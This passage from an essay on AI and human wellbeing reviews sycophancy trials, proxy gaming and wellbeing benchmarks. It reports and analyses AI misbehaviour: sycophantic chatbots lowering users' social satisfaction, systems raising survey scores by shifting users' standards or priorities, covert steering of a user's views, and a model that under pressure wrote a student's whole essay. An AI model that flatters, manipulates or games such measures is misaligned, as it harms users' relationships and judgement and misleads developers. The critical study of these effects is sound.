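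| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Overall mood | No clear difference |

The fall in social satisfaction is equivalent to about one person in five dropping by one point. If we picked one person at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The group without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, so the weekly satisfaction figures don't show whether either version was better or worse than no chatbot.

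Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot set a higher standard. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, that gap was 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction, but the researchers did not assign the gap at random, so something else may explain both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction. Their explanation fits the finding that people saw their friends about as much as before but enjoyed it less.

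In the final study, 500 new participants tried all three versions without labels and chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic version

 was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

A company could therefore measure what its users chose, how they rated each answer and how they felt afterwards, and the sycophantic version would score higher on all three. A survey of overall mood would show no difference, so the company would discover the harm only if it asked people about their friends.

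### Raising the score by changing the person

Suppose a developer gives up on ratings and trains a chatbot to raise users' answers to the life satisfaction question. This target covers the whole of a person's life, so it leaves out less. But the answer also depends on the person who gives it. A simple model of Peter's answer is

y = x − k + b

where x is how good his life seems to him, k is the standard he judges it by, and b is how generously he uses numbers. If x is 8, k is 4 and b is 0, he answers 4. A chatbot could raise his answer to 6 by helping him to improve his life by two points, by persuading him to expect two points less, or by getting him into the habit of giving higher numbers. The target rewards all three equally, and training will tend to find whichever is easiest. Talking someone into lower expectations may take a few evenings, while a change of career can take years.

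These changes don't have the same value. If only b rises, Peter's subjective wellbeing doesn't change. If k falls, he is sincerely more satisfied, but a sceptic will ask whether this is another adaptive preference.

A chatbot could also change what Peter cares about. Suppose he scores his career 3 and his marriage 9, and when he judges his life he gives his career 80 per cent of the weight and his marriage 20 per cent. His overall score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. One chatbot helps him retrain, which raises his career score to 6. Another leaves his career as it was but persuades him to reverse the weights.

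| What the chatbot does | Score with Peter's old weights | Score with the new weights | Answer Peter gives in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him to retrain | 6.6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Persuades him that his career matters less | 4.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Persuasion scores higher in the survey only because one life is scored with the old weights and the other with the new. Retraining gives him a better life by either set. A developer could prevent this by always using the old weights, but then the system would not be rewarded for helping people grow out of bad priorities. Someone who used to care only about gambling would count as worse off after losing interest in it.

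It is uncertain how much current systems change people in these ways. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot, published in 2025, in which repeated interaction with AI systems altered people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation changed how strongly people felt they had been in the right in a past conflict. Neither result shows that a chatbot can permanently change how someone judges their whole life, and no developer in these studies was training a system to do so.

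A good therapist also changes people's standards and priorities. If Peter is a perfectionist, therapy might lower k and shift his attention to his marriage, which would raise his score without changing his circumstances. His being glad of the change afterwards can't be what makes the therapy acceptable, because someone whom a chatbot had successfully manipulated would be glad too.

One difference is that Peter went to the therapist for this kind of help and could have said beforehand that he wanted to be less hard on himself. The change also comes about differently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts sycophancy with empathy, which involves taking another person's perspective to understand them. A therapist who understands Peter may tell him something unwelcome, such as that his standards would be unfair if applied to anyone else. Language models often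 give up a position when the user pushes back, and Du and colleagues observe that a private conversation with one has no bystanders who might object.

The best test is probably whether Peter's standards would stay lower if he learned the truth about his life and about how the chatbot influenced him. The same test separates sound contentment from the fox's belief that the grapes are sour. Lower standards would pass if they rest on an accurate view of what he can expect, but not if he lowered them because the chatbot exaggerated the risks of changing jobs. The life satisfaction score is the same in both cases, so training on it can't favour one over the other.

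### Objective measures fail too

Training systems on objective measures, such as exam marks or medical readings, rather than on people's feelings avoids only the failures that depend on how a person judges their own life. For example, a chatbot can't raise Joan's blood count by flattering her. Every other failure described so far can affect objective measures too.

Suppose a tutoring program has ten hours with each pupil. An hour explaining algebra adds 2 marks to the pupil's score on any algebra exam. An hour drilling the format of one exam adds 3 marks on that exam and none on others.

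| How the program uses ten hours | Gain on the exam it trains for | Gain on an exam in another format |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 20 marks | 20 marks |
| Drilling | 30 marks | 0 marks |

If developers train the program to raise marks on the first exam, it will drill pupils for that exam. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a teacher coaches pupils in general test-taking skills and the correlation between their marks on two tests falls. In their more extreme example, the teacher alters the grades. The practice marks in the Turkish school experiment were also objective, but they measured the combined performance of the pupils and the chatbot.

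Measures of friendship and health have similar weaknesses. A system designed to increase the number of visits Joan gets could arrange for ten people to stop by for five minutes each. One designed to lower her blood pressure might recommend a dose of medication that made her too dizzy to go out.

Even a perfect measure of an objective good would leave out other goods. A program that measured a pupil's understanding of algebra without error, and optimised only that, would have no reason to let the pupil stop for dinner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to any good missing from the target, whether subjective or objective.

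Objective measures have the advantage that someone else can check them. If Peter's life satisfaction rises from 4 to 9, nobody else can directly observe whether his standards have changed. But if a pupil's marks rise, a school can test whether the pupil understands algebra by setting an exam in another format, as long as the company hasn't started training on that exam too.

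## Who should decide what is good for the user?

A system that pursues objective goods such as knowledge, health and friendship will sometimes have a user who wants something else, and measuring those goods may not reveal this. An exam, for example, can show whether a pupil understands algebra, but not whether the pupil wanted to learn it. If the system acts against the user's wishes, it can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good.

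Suppose Colin has moved to a new city after a divorce. He has no friends there, and he hasn't spoken to his brother since they quarrelled. He is lonely, so he asks a chatbot to be his companion and never disagree with him. Colin is an adult, his request is legal, and he knows he is talking to software. But in a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people who used a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Granting Colin's request might therefore make it harder for him to make friends and reconcile with his brother.

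### Informing, nudging, refusing and steering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will, on the grounds that they will be better off or protected from harm. *Internal and External Paternalism* divides the idea into three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. by doing something or omitting to do it, they limit the other's liberty or interfere with their decision-making;
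2. they do so against the other's will, without their consent, or without regard to their values and preferences;
3. they do so for the other's own good.

The chatbot's developers could have it respond to Colin in at least four ways.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Can Colin have what he asked for? | Does he know what is going on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells him once that constant agreement may make other people seem less satisfying, then does as he asked | Yes | Yes |
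| Nudging | Starts in a frank mode, which he can change in the settings | Yes, with a little effort | Yes, if he looks |
| Refusing | Offers to keep him company but not to agree with everything | Not from this product | Yes |
| Covert steering | Promises to agree, then gradually softens his view of his brother | No, though he believes he has it | No |

Informing hardly meets the first condition, since Colin keeps all his options and knows more about them. Refusing meets it, because the definition covers omissions, so whether refusing is paternalistic depends on the reason. A company that refuses because it fears a lawsuit is not acting for Colin's good, although he gets the same answer as he would if it were.

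Covert steering meets all three conditions, and it is worse than refusing even if it does Colin more good. He can argue with a refusal or use another chatbot, but he can't object to steering he doesn't know about. If he discovers it, he will have reason to doubt everything else the chatbot has told him.

A developer can therefore promote Colin's friendships without paternalism by having the chatbot inform him and then leave the choice to him. The charge of paternalism is stronger against training a system to increase the number of friends people have, because the system will use whatever method works, and covert steering may work better than a warning.

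### Doing what he asks

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two liberal arguments for not interfering with a choice like Colin's. One is the practical argument that, over time, allowing paternalism usually hurts people more than it helps them, or at best helps them less than ruling it out altogether would. The other is that Colin has a right to autonomy, which paternalism violates even when it benefits him.

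The practical argument is persuasive here because Colin knows things the chatbot doesn't. Perhaps his wife criticised him every day for ten years and he needs a rest from criticism, or his brother cheated him. Companies also have their own interests, and a company that is allowed to override its users' choices for their own good can present a commercial decision as concern for them. For example, it could have the companion urge Colin to stay and talk because he seems upset.

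In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds both arguments in the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Dworkin points out that the practical one creates only a presumption against interfering, which strong enough evidence of harm could defeat. He thinks even the argument from free choice allows some kinds of paternalism.

Heavy-handed guidance can also fail to achieve its aim. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for long-term wellbeing, cites research on reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. If the chatbot lectures Colin about friendship, he may switch to one that doesn't.

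The main difficulty with following expressed preferences is that a product can shape the preferences it follows. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) observes that behaviour also forms preferences, although people usually assume that preferences determine behaviour. After a year of constant agreement from his companion, Colin may find ordinary disagreement unbearable and want the companion more than ever, and it would then be satisfying a want that it had partly created.

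This objection applies when Colin renews his subscription, but not to his first request, which he makes before the companion has affected him. A developer who wants to follow preferences could ask Colin at the start what he hopes his life will be like in a year, and show him his answer a year later. He might have changed his mind for good reasons, but he could at least notice the change.

Even Colin's first request can be a poor guide to what would benefit him. *Position* cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety, and attention to other people to higher wellbeing. These correlations may arise because unhappy people think about themselves more, but the paper also cites interventions in which encouraging people to help others improved their wellbeing. If these results apply to Colin, an evening helping a neighbour might benefit him more than the evening he asked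 for.

### Going by what he cares about

Colin's request is a preference about his evenings. If asked what matters to him, he might say he wants people in his life who really know him. These can conflict, and Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue in *Well-Being Policy* that institutions should go by what matters to the person. They discuss government policy, but their argument extends naturally to a company whose product affects how people live.

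Their view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, is about what institutions may do and leaves open what wellbeing is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions must respect the people they are trying to help.
2. Promoting someone's wellbeing according to a theory they reject fails to respect them, even if the theory is true.
3. So a policy that aims at wellbeing should promote what its beneficiaries themselves see as good for them.

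On this view, an institution should promote pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for someone who follows Aristotle. The second step is the controversial one, but a comparison with medicine supports it. A doctor can be certain that a patient's religious objection to a blood transfusion is mistaken and still be wrong to give the transfusion by force. The comparison is weaker for milder measures, such as showing Colin a list of local clubs he didn't ask for, because these hardly insult the person.

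Haybron and Tiberius want policy to promote "personal welfare values", the values that people see as bearing on their own wellbeing, rather than defer to every preference. Colin's wish to be known by other people is one of these values. His belief that rich countries should take in more refugees is also a value, but it has little to do with how well his own life goes.

A critic can object that this view is less neutral between theories of wellbeing than it looks. If people's values are only evidence of what is good for them, we need a theory of wellbeing to judge how good that evidence is. Haybron and Tiberius can reply that their case rests on respect and doesn't require people to be reliable judges of their own good. But if someone's values are badly mistaken, the policy will respect that person without making them better off.

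A chatbot also has to find out what Colin's values are, and it could ask him. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower people, describes replies that direct users back to their own values, such as "What matters most to you here?", and replies that leave the decision with them. Such replies are respectful and easy to give, but a lonely man who has just asked for company may be irritated to get a question instead.

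An AI system could instead infer Colin's values from what he does. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their ordinary computer use, and warns of paternalism. AI output often sounds authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind it. The paper suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. Colin might still dislike having a machine draw conclusions about his loneliness, even if they were accurate.

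### What a ranking leaves out

Developers usually represent what people want as a preference ranking. Colin's might be:

agreeing companion > frank companion > no companion

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rankings like this discard most of what matters. An impulse, an addiction, social pressure and a lifelong commitment can all produce the same ranking. If someone puts career before relationships, the ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or afraid of their father. Rankings also leave out people's reasons, such as valuing health to be there for their children.

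Economists have tried to fix rankings by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting for people's biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to judge which conditions rule out a choice, and that judgement can't come from the ranking itself. Even collecting preferences involves a view about what matters. With 100 possible replies to Colin, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare, so somebody has to choose which few to ask him about.

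Written principles, the other common method, can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that free text has too little structure to settle hard cases. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't specify whether a chatbot should agree with Colin or be honest with him.

They propose "thick" models of value instead, which set rules for what counts as a value and record how it connects to other things, without saying which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A thick record of Colin's request might look like this:

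| What the model records | Colin's answer |
|---|---|
| What he pays attention to when choosing company | Whether he can finish a story without being corrected |
| Why it matters | He can relax only with people who don't make him feel stupid |
| Where it came from | It began in the last years of his marriage |
| What it means socially | Taking his side is how a friend shows loyalty |
| What he would consider an improvement | Someone who understands him well enough to be honest without hurting him |

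This record suggests a companion that lets him finish, remembers his stories and is willing to say gently that his brother may have a point. That option wasn't in the ranking, so no method of satisfying the ranking would have led to it.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who co-wrote the paper, have tested a method of this kind. They had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a position, such as that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they said they were paying attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".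 In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is encouraging for people who disagree about abortion, but people can agree that a procedure is fair without living better because of it. The interviewer may also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions the user accepted. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and leave open how to tell real help with someone's values from subtle manipulation.

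The grammar is not completely neutral either, because someone chose its rules, even if most people could accept them. The interview method excludes anything people value only as a means, and it has people judge which values are wiser.

### Letting users and communities define flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively help people to flourish, in addition to work on preventing harm. The paper's contributors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who give their own views and not their employers'. They argue that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still do people little good. Someone who consults a doctor or lawyer wants better judgement than their own as well as obedience, and still makes the final decision.

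To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to say what flourishing means for them. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else sets the goals. On a good day, Colin could tell the chatbot to challenge him if he hasn't seen anyone for a week. If it then challenges him on a bad day, it is following his instructions. People who want a system that simply obeys could have one.

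This kind of consent raises a problem if Colin changes his mind and, on the bad day, tells the chatbot to stop challenging him. His earlier instruction would be useless if the chatbot always obeyed the new one, but he could never cancel it if the chatbot always refused. A reasonable compromise might be to let him cancel the arrangement at any time, with the change taking effect the next morning. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and leave the question open.

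They also recognise that every system starts with values. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb but will help make a factory farm more efficient already reflects a moral view, though its developers may describe it only as safe. Its manner reflects values too. If Colin never opens the settings, the developer has decided for him how often his companion should disagree with him. He can decide for himself what flourishing means only if he knows he has a choice.

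Laukkonen and colleagues propose a market in which other organisations supply the values added to a general model. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might elect a council to set the chatbot's tone. People could switch arrangements, which would give some protection to anyone who disagrees with their community.

However, a market will also sell Colin the companion that never disagrees. If the market's rules forbid it, whoever writes them has decided what is good for him. If they allow it, the proposal gives Colin the same result as doing what he asks. It might still help people who want to change and need support. They probably outnumber those who want only a flatterer. The proposal does less for people who don't see that they have a problem.

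### Taking the product off the market

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, think developers should not offer Colin a companion. They divide AI products into three groups: those that are clearly good for flourishing or harmless to it, such as help with travel plans or surgery; those that help up to a point; and those that are clearly harmful. They consider relational chatbots, which act as friends or partners, the clearest example of harmful products, and conclude that developers should discontinue "most or all" of them. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele uses a stronger word, "eliminated".

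VanderWeele and Teubner accept that an AI companion may relieve loneliness for a while. But they worry that it takes time and motivation away from meeting people, and leads users to expect more sympathy than a real friend or partner can give. Users then become worse at relationships, which also affects the people around them. VanderWeele and Teubner also observe that many of AI's benefits are means to something else, whereas many of its threats are to things that are good in themselves, such as friendship.

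Their best argument is the effect on other people, because it isn't paternalistic. If Colin's companion makes him a worse brother and colleague, some of the harm from his choice falls on other people. Society already restricts some pleasures because they harm others. But the size of the effect matters, and nobody has measured it.

The evidence about users is also too weak to support the conclusion. In the trials so far, which lasted three or four weeks, companions and warm chatbots had little measurable effect on people's emotional health, good or bad. VanderWeele and Teubner call long-term harm "likely", which is a reasonable worry, but longer trials have yet to test it. Ending these products would also override the judgment of adults who report that they benefit. Some of them are housebound or have nobody else to talk to, and they would lose the most.

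Companion apps would also be hard to define. If every one of them closed, Colin could still ask a general chatbot to act as a friend. A rule against that would have to cover ordinary conversation, and a narrower rule would mainly affect people who don't know how to prompt a general chatbot this way.

VanderWeele and Teubner mostly address what developers and users ought to do, and leave regulation aside, though they want developers to justify relational products and to be legally accountable for harm. They would not object to chatbots in general, and they favour tools that teach autistic children social skills, for example, as long as the tools lead the children back to other people. VanderWeele also proposes that every chatbot should regularly remind users that it isn't human and may be wrong, and should suggest that they do something else or see someone in person. These milder measures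 would let Colin keep his companion and, given the evidence, are easier to defend than removing it.

### One friend and a hundred million users

If a friend bluntly tells Colin that he should call his brother, nobody would see that as a threat to his autonomy. An AI system that gives the same advice is in a different position, partly because it advises so many people. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month.

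Friends give bad advice too, but they make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser leans by some amount towards or away from reconciliation, where zero is the right balance. If n people each have their own adviser, the leans have a standard deviation of σ, and any two leans have a correlation of ρ, the average lean across all n people has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If σ is 1 and a million people consult independent friends, ρ is 0 and the average lean is typically about 0.001, because the mistakes cancel. Friends from one culture share some of their mistakes, so ρ might be 0.1, which makes the average lean typically about 0.32. If everyone consults the same system and it leans the same way with all of them, ρ is 1 and the average lean is typically 1. Each person's advice is no worse than before, but the errors now all point in the same direction.

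When an AI system has many users, a small bias in its advice can have large effects that no single user could detect. If a system with 100 million users recommends cutting off difficult relatives slightly too often, and one user in a thousand follows that advice, 100,000 people will stop speaking to someone in their family.

Colin can also judge his friend's advice by what he knows about the friend, for example that the friend gets on with his own brother. He can ask a second friend, who will probably see things differently. But two chatbots built on the same model may give him the same opinion in different words. Laukkonen and colleagues call the developer of such a model a "values chokepoint". They point out that language models already push back and mildly scold their users, which can gradually change a culture's norms.

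The large number of people who use an AI system is a reason for variety and openness about values, but not for obedience to users. A system that agreed with 100 million people about their quarrels would also spread the view that they were all in the right.

### Children and people in crisis

The arguments for deferring to Colin assume that he is an adult choosing freely. Arneson describes soft paternalism as the doctrine that restricting someone's action for their own good is justifiable only if they did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. A soft paternalist would check that Colin understands his request and then grant it. The same doctrine permits much more protection for a child.

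A nine-year-old who asks for an AI friend that never disagrees has little experience of friendship to base the request on. The child's considered values are also a weaker guide than an adult's, because they are still forming and the AI friend would help shape them. Someone else, usually a parent, has to decide, and it makes sense for them to favour whatever keeps the child's later choices open. Learning to cope with disagreement does this, because an adult who can cope with it can still choose to avoid it.

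Teenagers are a harder case, because their judgement is often good and they value privacy. Many also use AI companions. VanderWeele and Teubner cite one study in which 33 per cent of American teenagers said they used them for social interaction and relationships, and another in which 52 per cent used them regularly. Some limits are uncontroversial. More than 90 per cent of the public oppose sexually explicit conversations between chatbots and minors, yet VanderWeele and Teubner report that some companies designed their systems to allow such conversations.

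An adult's situation can change within an evening. Suppose Colin, who has asked his AI companion never to disagree with him, tells it that nobody would miss him if he were dead. Under that condition, the companion would have to agree. Colin almost certainly didn't have this in mind when he set the condition, and a suicidal person's wishes may not be settled or voluntary. Someone who normally favours following users' preferences can therefore accept that the chatbot should contradict him and urge him to contact someone who can help. VanderWeele and Teubner note that search engines typically direct people who ask about suicide methods to mental health services, but some other systems lack this protection.

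A crisis is hard to recognise reliably. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves one, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it will flag 90 people in crisis and 999 who are not, so only about one flag in twelve will be right. (The rates are invented, but any rare condition causes the same problem.) The response to a flag should therefore do little harm when the flag is wrong. Asking the user directly whether they are thinking of suicide, and giving them a number to call, does little harm if they are not in crisis. Ending the conversation would puzzle or hurt the eleven in twelve who were wrongly flagged, and would leave the person in crisis alone.

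## How are AI systems designed and tested for wellbeing now?

After deciding how Colin's chatbot should treat him, the company behind it has to find out whether the chatbot behaves that way and whether Colin is better off as a result. The company can test the behaviour using only the chatbot's replies, but to test the effect on Colin it needs information about him, which takes longer to collect and costs more. Under an engineering standard from 2020, companies collect that information, but two prominent benchmarks that have appeared since then score only the replies.

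### A standard for assessing wellbeing

IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 7010 in 2020 as a procedure for assessing how an AI product affects people's wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that wrote the procedure, explain it in *IEEE 7010*. Companies follow it voluntarily, and IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a standard with binding requirements.

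The assessment has five activities. If the company behind Colin's companion carried them out, it would:

1. ask itself what the product is for, who uses it, whom else it affects, and what good and harm it might do, then interview users and other people affected, such as Colin's brother;
2. choose indicators of those effects, recording the source of each one, the reason for choosing it and any changes made to it;
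3. collect data before people start using the product and again over time, from users and from similar people;
4. analyse the changes and use the results to improve the product;
5. repeat the process, with better indicators and better data each time.

IEEE 7010 covers both subjective and objective wellbeing, with indicators from twelve domains: affect, satisfaction with life, psychological wellbeing, health, education, work, economy, community, culture, government, environment and human settlements. The first three are mainly subjective, and most of the others concern goods that people have regardless of how they feel. Colin's company could track his life satisfaction alongside the number of people he met last week. The company would put both on a dashboard, and if a redesign raised one and lowered the other, it would have to decide for itself which mattered more.

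The third activity does the most to separate the product's effect from everything else. Suppose users' average life satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.4 in six months, while the average among similar people who don't use the product rises from 6.1 to 6.3. Then

estimated effect = (6.4 − 6.0) − (6.3 − 6.1) = 0.2

This estimate is right only if users would have improved by the same 0.2 without the product. That is doubtful if many of them, like Colin, downloaded it at a low point. Schiff and colleagues accept that changes are hard to tie to a particular product, but see this as a reason to improve assessments rather than abandon them.

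There is little evidence that companies have used the standard. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues had no real case studies to report and relied on hypothetical ones about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active, and IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* aims to continue the work, but neither fact shows that a company has completed an assessment or that its users were better off afterwards.

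### From measuring to designing

*Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises IEEE 7010 for not directly guiding designers from an assessment to a change in the product. For example, a company could follow the standard, discover that its users are getting lonelier, and still not know what to change.

Designers can think of a product and its users as a feedback loop, like a thermostat that measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches on the heating. Every part of the loop is harder to build for wellbeing than for temperature. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) groups the difficulties into four problems.

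| Problem | Why it is hard | Example from Colin's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling wellbeing in context | Different parts of wellbeing matter for different products, and a change can have many causes | Colin feels better in April, but he has also found a new flatmate |
| Assessing it | Designers lack methods for turning what people describe in interviews into numbers a system can use | Colin says the chatbot is company of a sort |
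| Intervening | Designers have few examples of how an algorithm, an interface or its content affects wellbeing | The company could change the replies, cut notifications or organise meetings between users |
| Staying aligned over time | Goals conflict, and wellbeing changes slowly while companies optimise quickly | More freedom to choose a flattering companion may mean less contact with friends |

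Measuring a change in wellbeing can take much longer than releasing a new version, which is a serious obstacle. Suppose a company releases a version every two weeks but needs six months to see whether life satisfaction has changed. It will have released 13 more versions before it has a result for the first. The company can slow down, though its competitors may not, or it can use a faster measure, such as ratings after each conversation. Those ratings are the kind of proxy that led OpenAI's GPT-4o towards flattery.

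Van der Maden and colleagues also point out that designers can change more than the algorithm. For a video service such as Netflix, they suggest changing autoplay, giving the board measures of success other than engagement and growth, or starting a club for viewers. By the same reasoning, closing a companion app at 11 p.m. might help Colin more than improving its replies would.

Delft University of Technology built a feedback loop of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (2023) describes My Wellness Check, which assessed the wellbeing of 20,311 students and staff over two years. The designers developed the questions with students, staff and mental health professionals. People at the university, from senior administrators to individual students, then decided how to act on the answers. The system relied on self-reports,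 so it mainly tracked subjective wellbeing.

In an experiment with 1,719 people, the university's own questionnaire had more predictive value than other wellbeing questionnaires, and participants found it better to use. This is evidence that the measuring part of the loop worked. The designers acknowledge that proving the whole system worked would also require knowing whether the university's actions made people better off.

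### Testing a model's answers

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These rules concern the model's behaviour, so a developer could confirm that its model follows them all without learning anything about its users. The developer also has to run the right tests, which OpenAI failed to do before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's two surveys of Claude users in 2026 provide a different kind of evidence, because they asked people about their own lives and abilities.

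Outsiders can compare models with a benchmark, a common set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, first published in July 2025, is meant to measure how well models' answers support human flourishing. It scores answers on six dimensions from VanderWeele's flourishing questionnaire (character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and finances) and on a seventh, faith.

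*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 807 questions. The paper calls about 43 per cent of them "objective", meaning that they test facts, whether or not they concern an objective good. The other 57 per cent are open-ended and call for judgement.

The model answers each question once, with no follow-up. Other language models then mark the answer, each acting as a specialist in one dimension. All seven judges mark every open-ended answer, so an answer can earn marks outside its main subject. For example, advice about debt that also covers the user's duties to their family could earn marks for relationships and character as well as finances.

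The benchmark's makers scale the scores from 0 to 100 and combine them with a geometric mean, as UNDP does for the Human Development Index. Skytland and colleagues write that this stops strength in one dimension from compensating for weakness in another, but that is an exaggeration. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and only 40 on faith gets about 80 overall, the same as a model that scores 80 on everything:

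90^(6/7) × 40^(1/7) ≈ 80

In the original tests of 28 models, overall scores ran from the high 40s to the high 80s. Models did better on finances and health than on faith, relationships and purpose. Skytland and colleagues then asked how models would do by a specifically Christian standard. They kept the same questions and formula, but rewrote the marking criteria and had the judges play Christian experts. On a Christian account, for example, health is stewardship of one's body, and money is something God entrusts to people so they can serve others.

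Across 20 models, scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian standard, and 31 points lower for faith and spirituality. Skytland and colleagues attribute this to "Procedural Secularism", meaning that models avoid theological commitments, prioritize individual autonomy and use the language of therapy.

Some fall in scores was predictable, since a model that doesn't know a user's religion has little reason to mention God in advice about a mortgage. Stricter marking may also explain part of the fall. Researchers could test this by writing equally demanding criteria from a Muslim, Buddhist or secular humanist point of view and seeing whether scores fell as much. Even so, the result shows how much a flourishing score depends on the account of flourishing behind it, and a developer who trained a model to raise the score would be adopting that account for every user.

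By either standard, the benchmark measures only the model's behaviour. A model can score 90 for happiness without making anyone happier, because no user takes part in the test.

### Conversations under pressure

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated conversations of up to six turns, because a test with one question and one answer can't detect a model that starts well but gives in when the user insists. It takes 809 metrics from 26 sources, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A model passes 460 of these by showing a desirable behaviour and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one.

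A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. The researchers ran every version with ten models:

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and was instructed to push the model towards failure. At planned points, the simulated user might mention a deadline, challenge the last reply or reveal something important. GPT-5.6 Luna then read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour occurred.

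The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations (95 per cent interval 66.2 to 71.0) and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent (50.4 to 55.6). Pass rates varied much more between models for avoiding harm (29.8 to 68.4 per cent) than for desirable behaviour (59.2 to 75.1 per cent). The table gives the averages for five of the fourteen areas.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
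|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning had the lowest scores of any area on both measures. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. It later refused to invent references, but it had already done the thinking that the student was supposed to do. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base got similar help and did worse in their exam.

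These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because most users don't set out to make a chatbot misbehave. The team's own reviewers found significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent of a sample of conversations. The two sets of metrics test different things, so the gap between 68.7 and 53.1 per cent doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than doing good.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 per cent of the cases that the researchers used for this comparison. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

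κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that the judge and the experts would agree about 50 per cent of the time by chance, and that the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over that level. However, the comparison appears to rest on only 36 conversations, from an earlier set of models. If the judge matched the experts in 30 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement rate is roughly 68 to 92 per cent.

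The experts often disagreed with one another too. Pairs of experts agreed only 44 per cent of the time on whether a model had guided a learner step by step, the lowest agreement on any of the four metrics that several experts rated. The low scores for supporting learning may well mean that models do it poorly, but this is also the area where people seem least sure what good support looks like. Some reviewers also questioned whether feeling close to an AI should always count as harmful.

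GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten models it judged. It came second for both desirable behaviour and avoiding harm, and its close relative GPT-5.6 Terra came first. The judge could have favoured replies that resembled its own, though both models may have deserved their places. Repeating the marking with a judge from another company would help to show whether the judge was biased.

### From a score to a person's life

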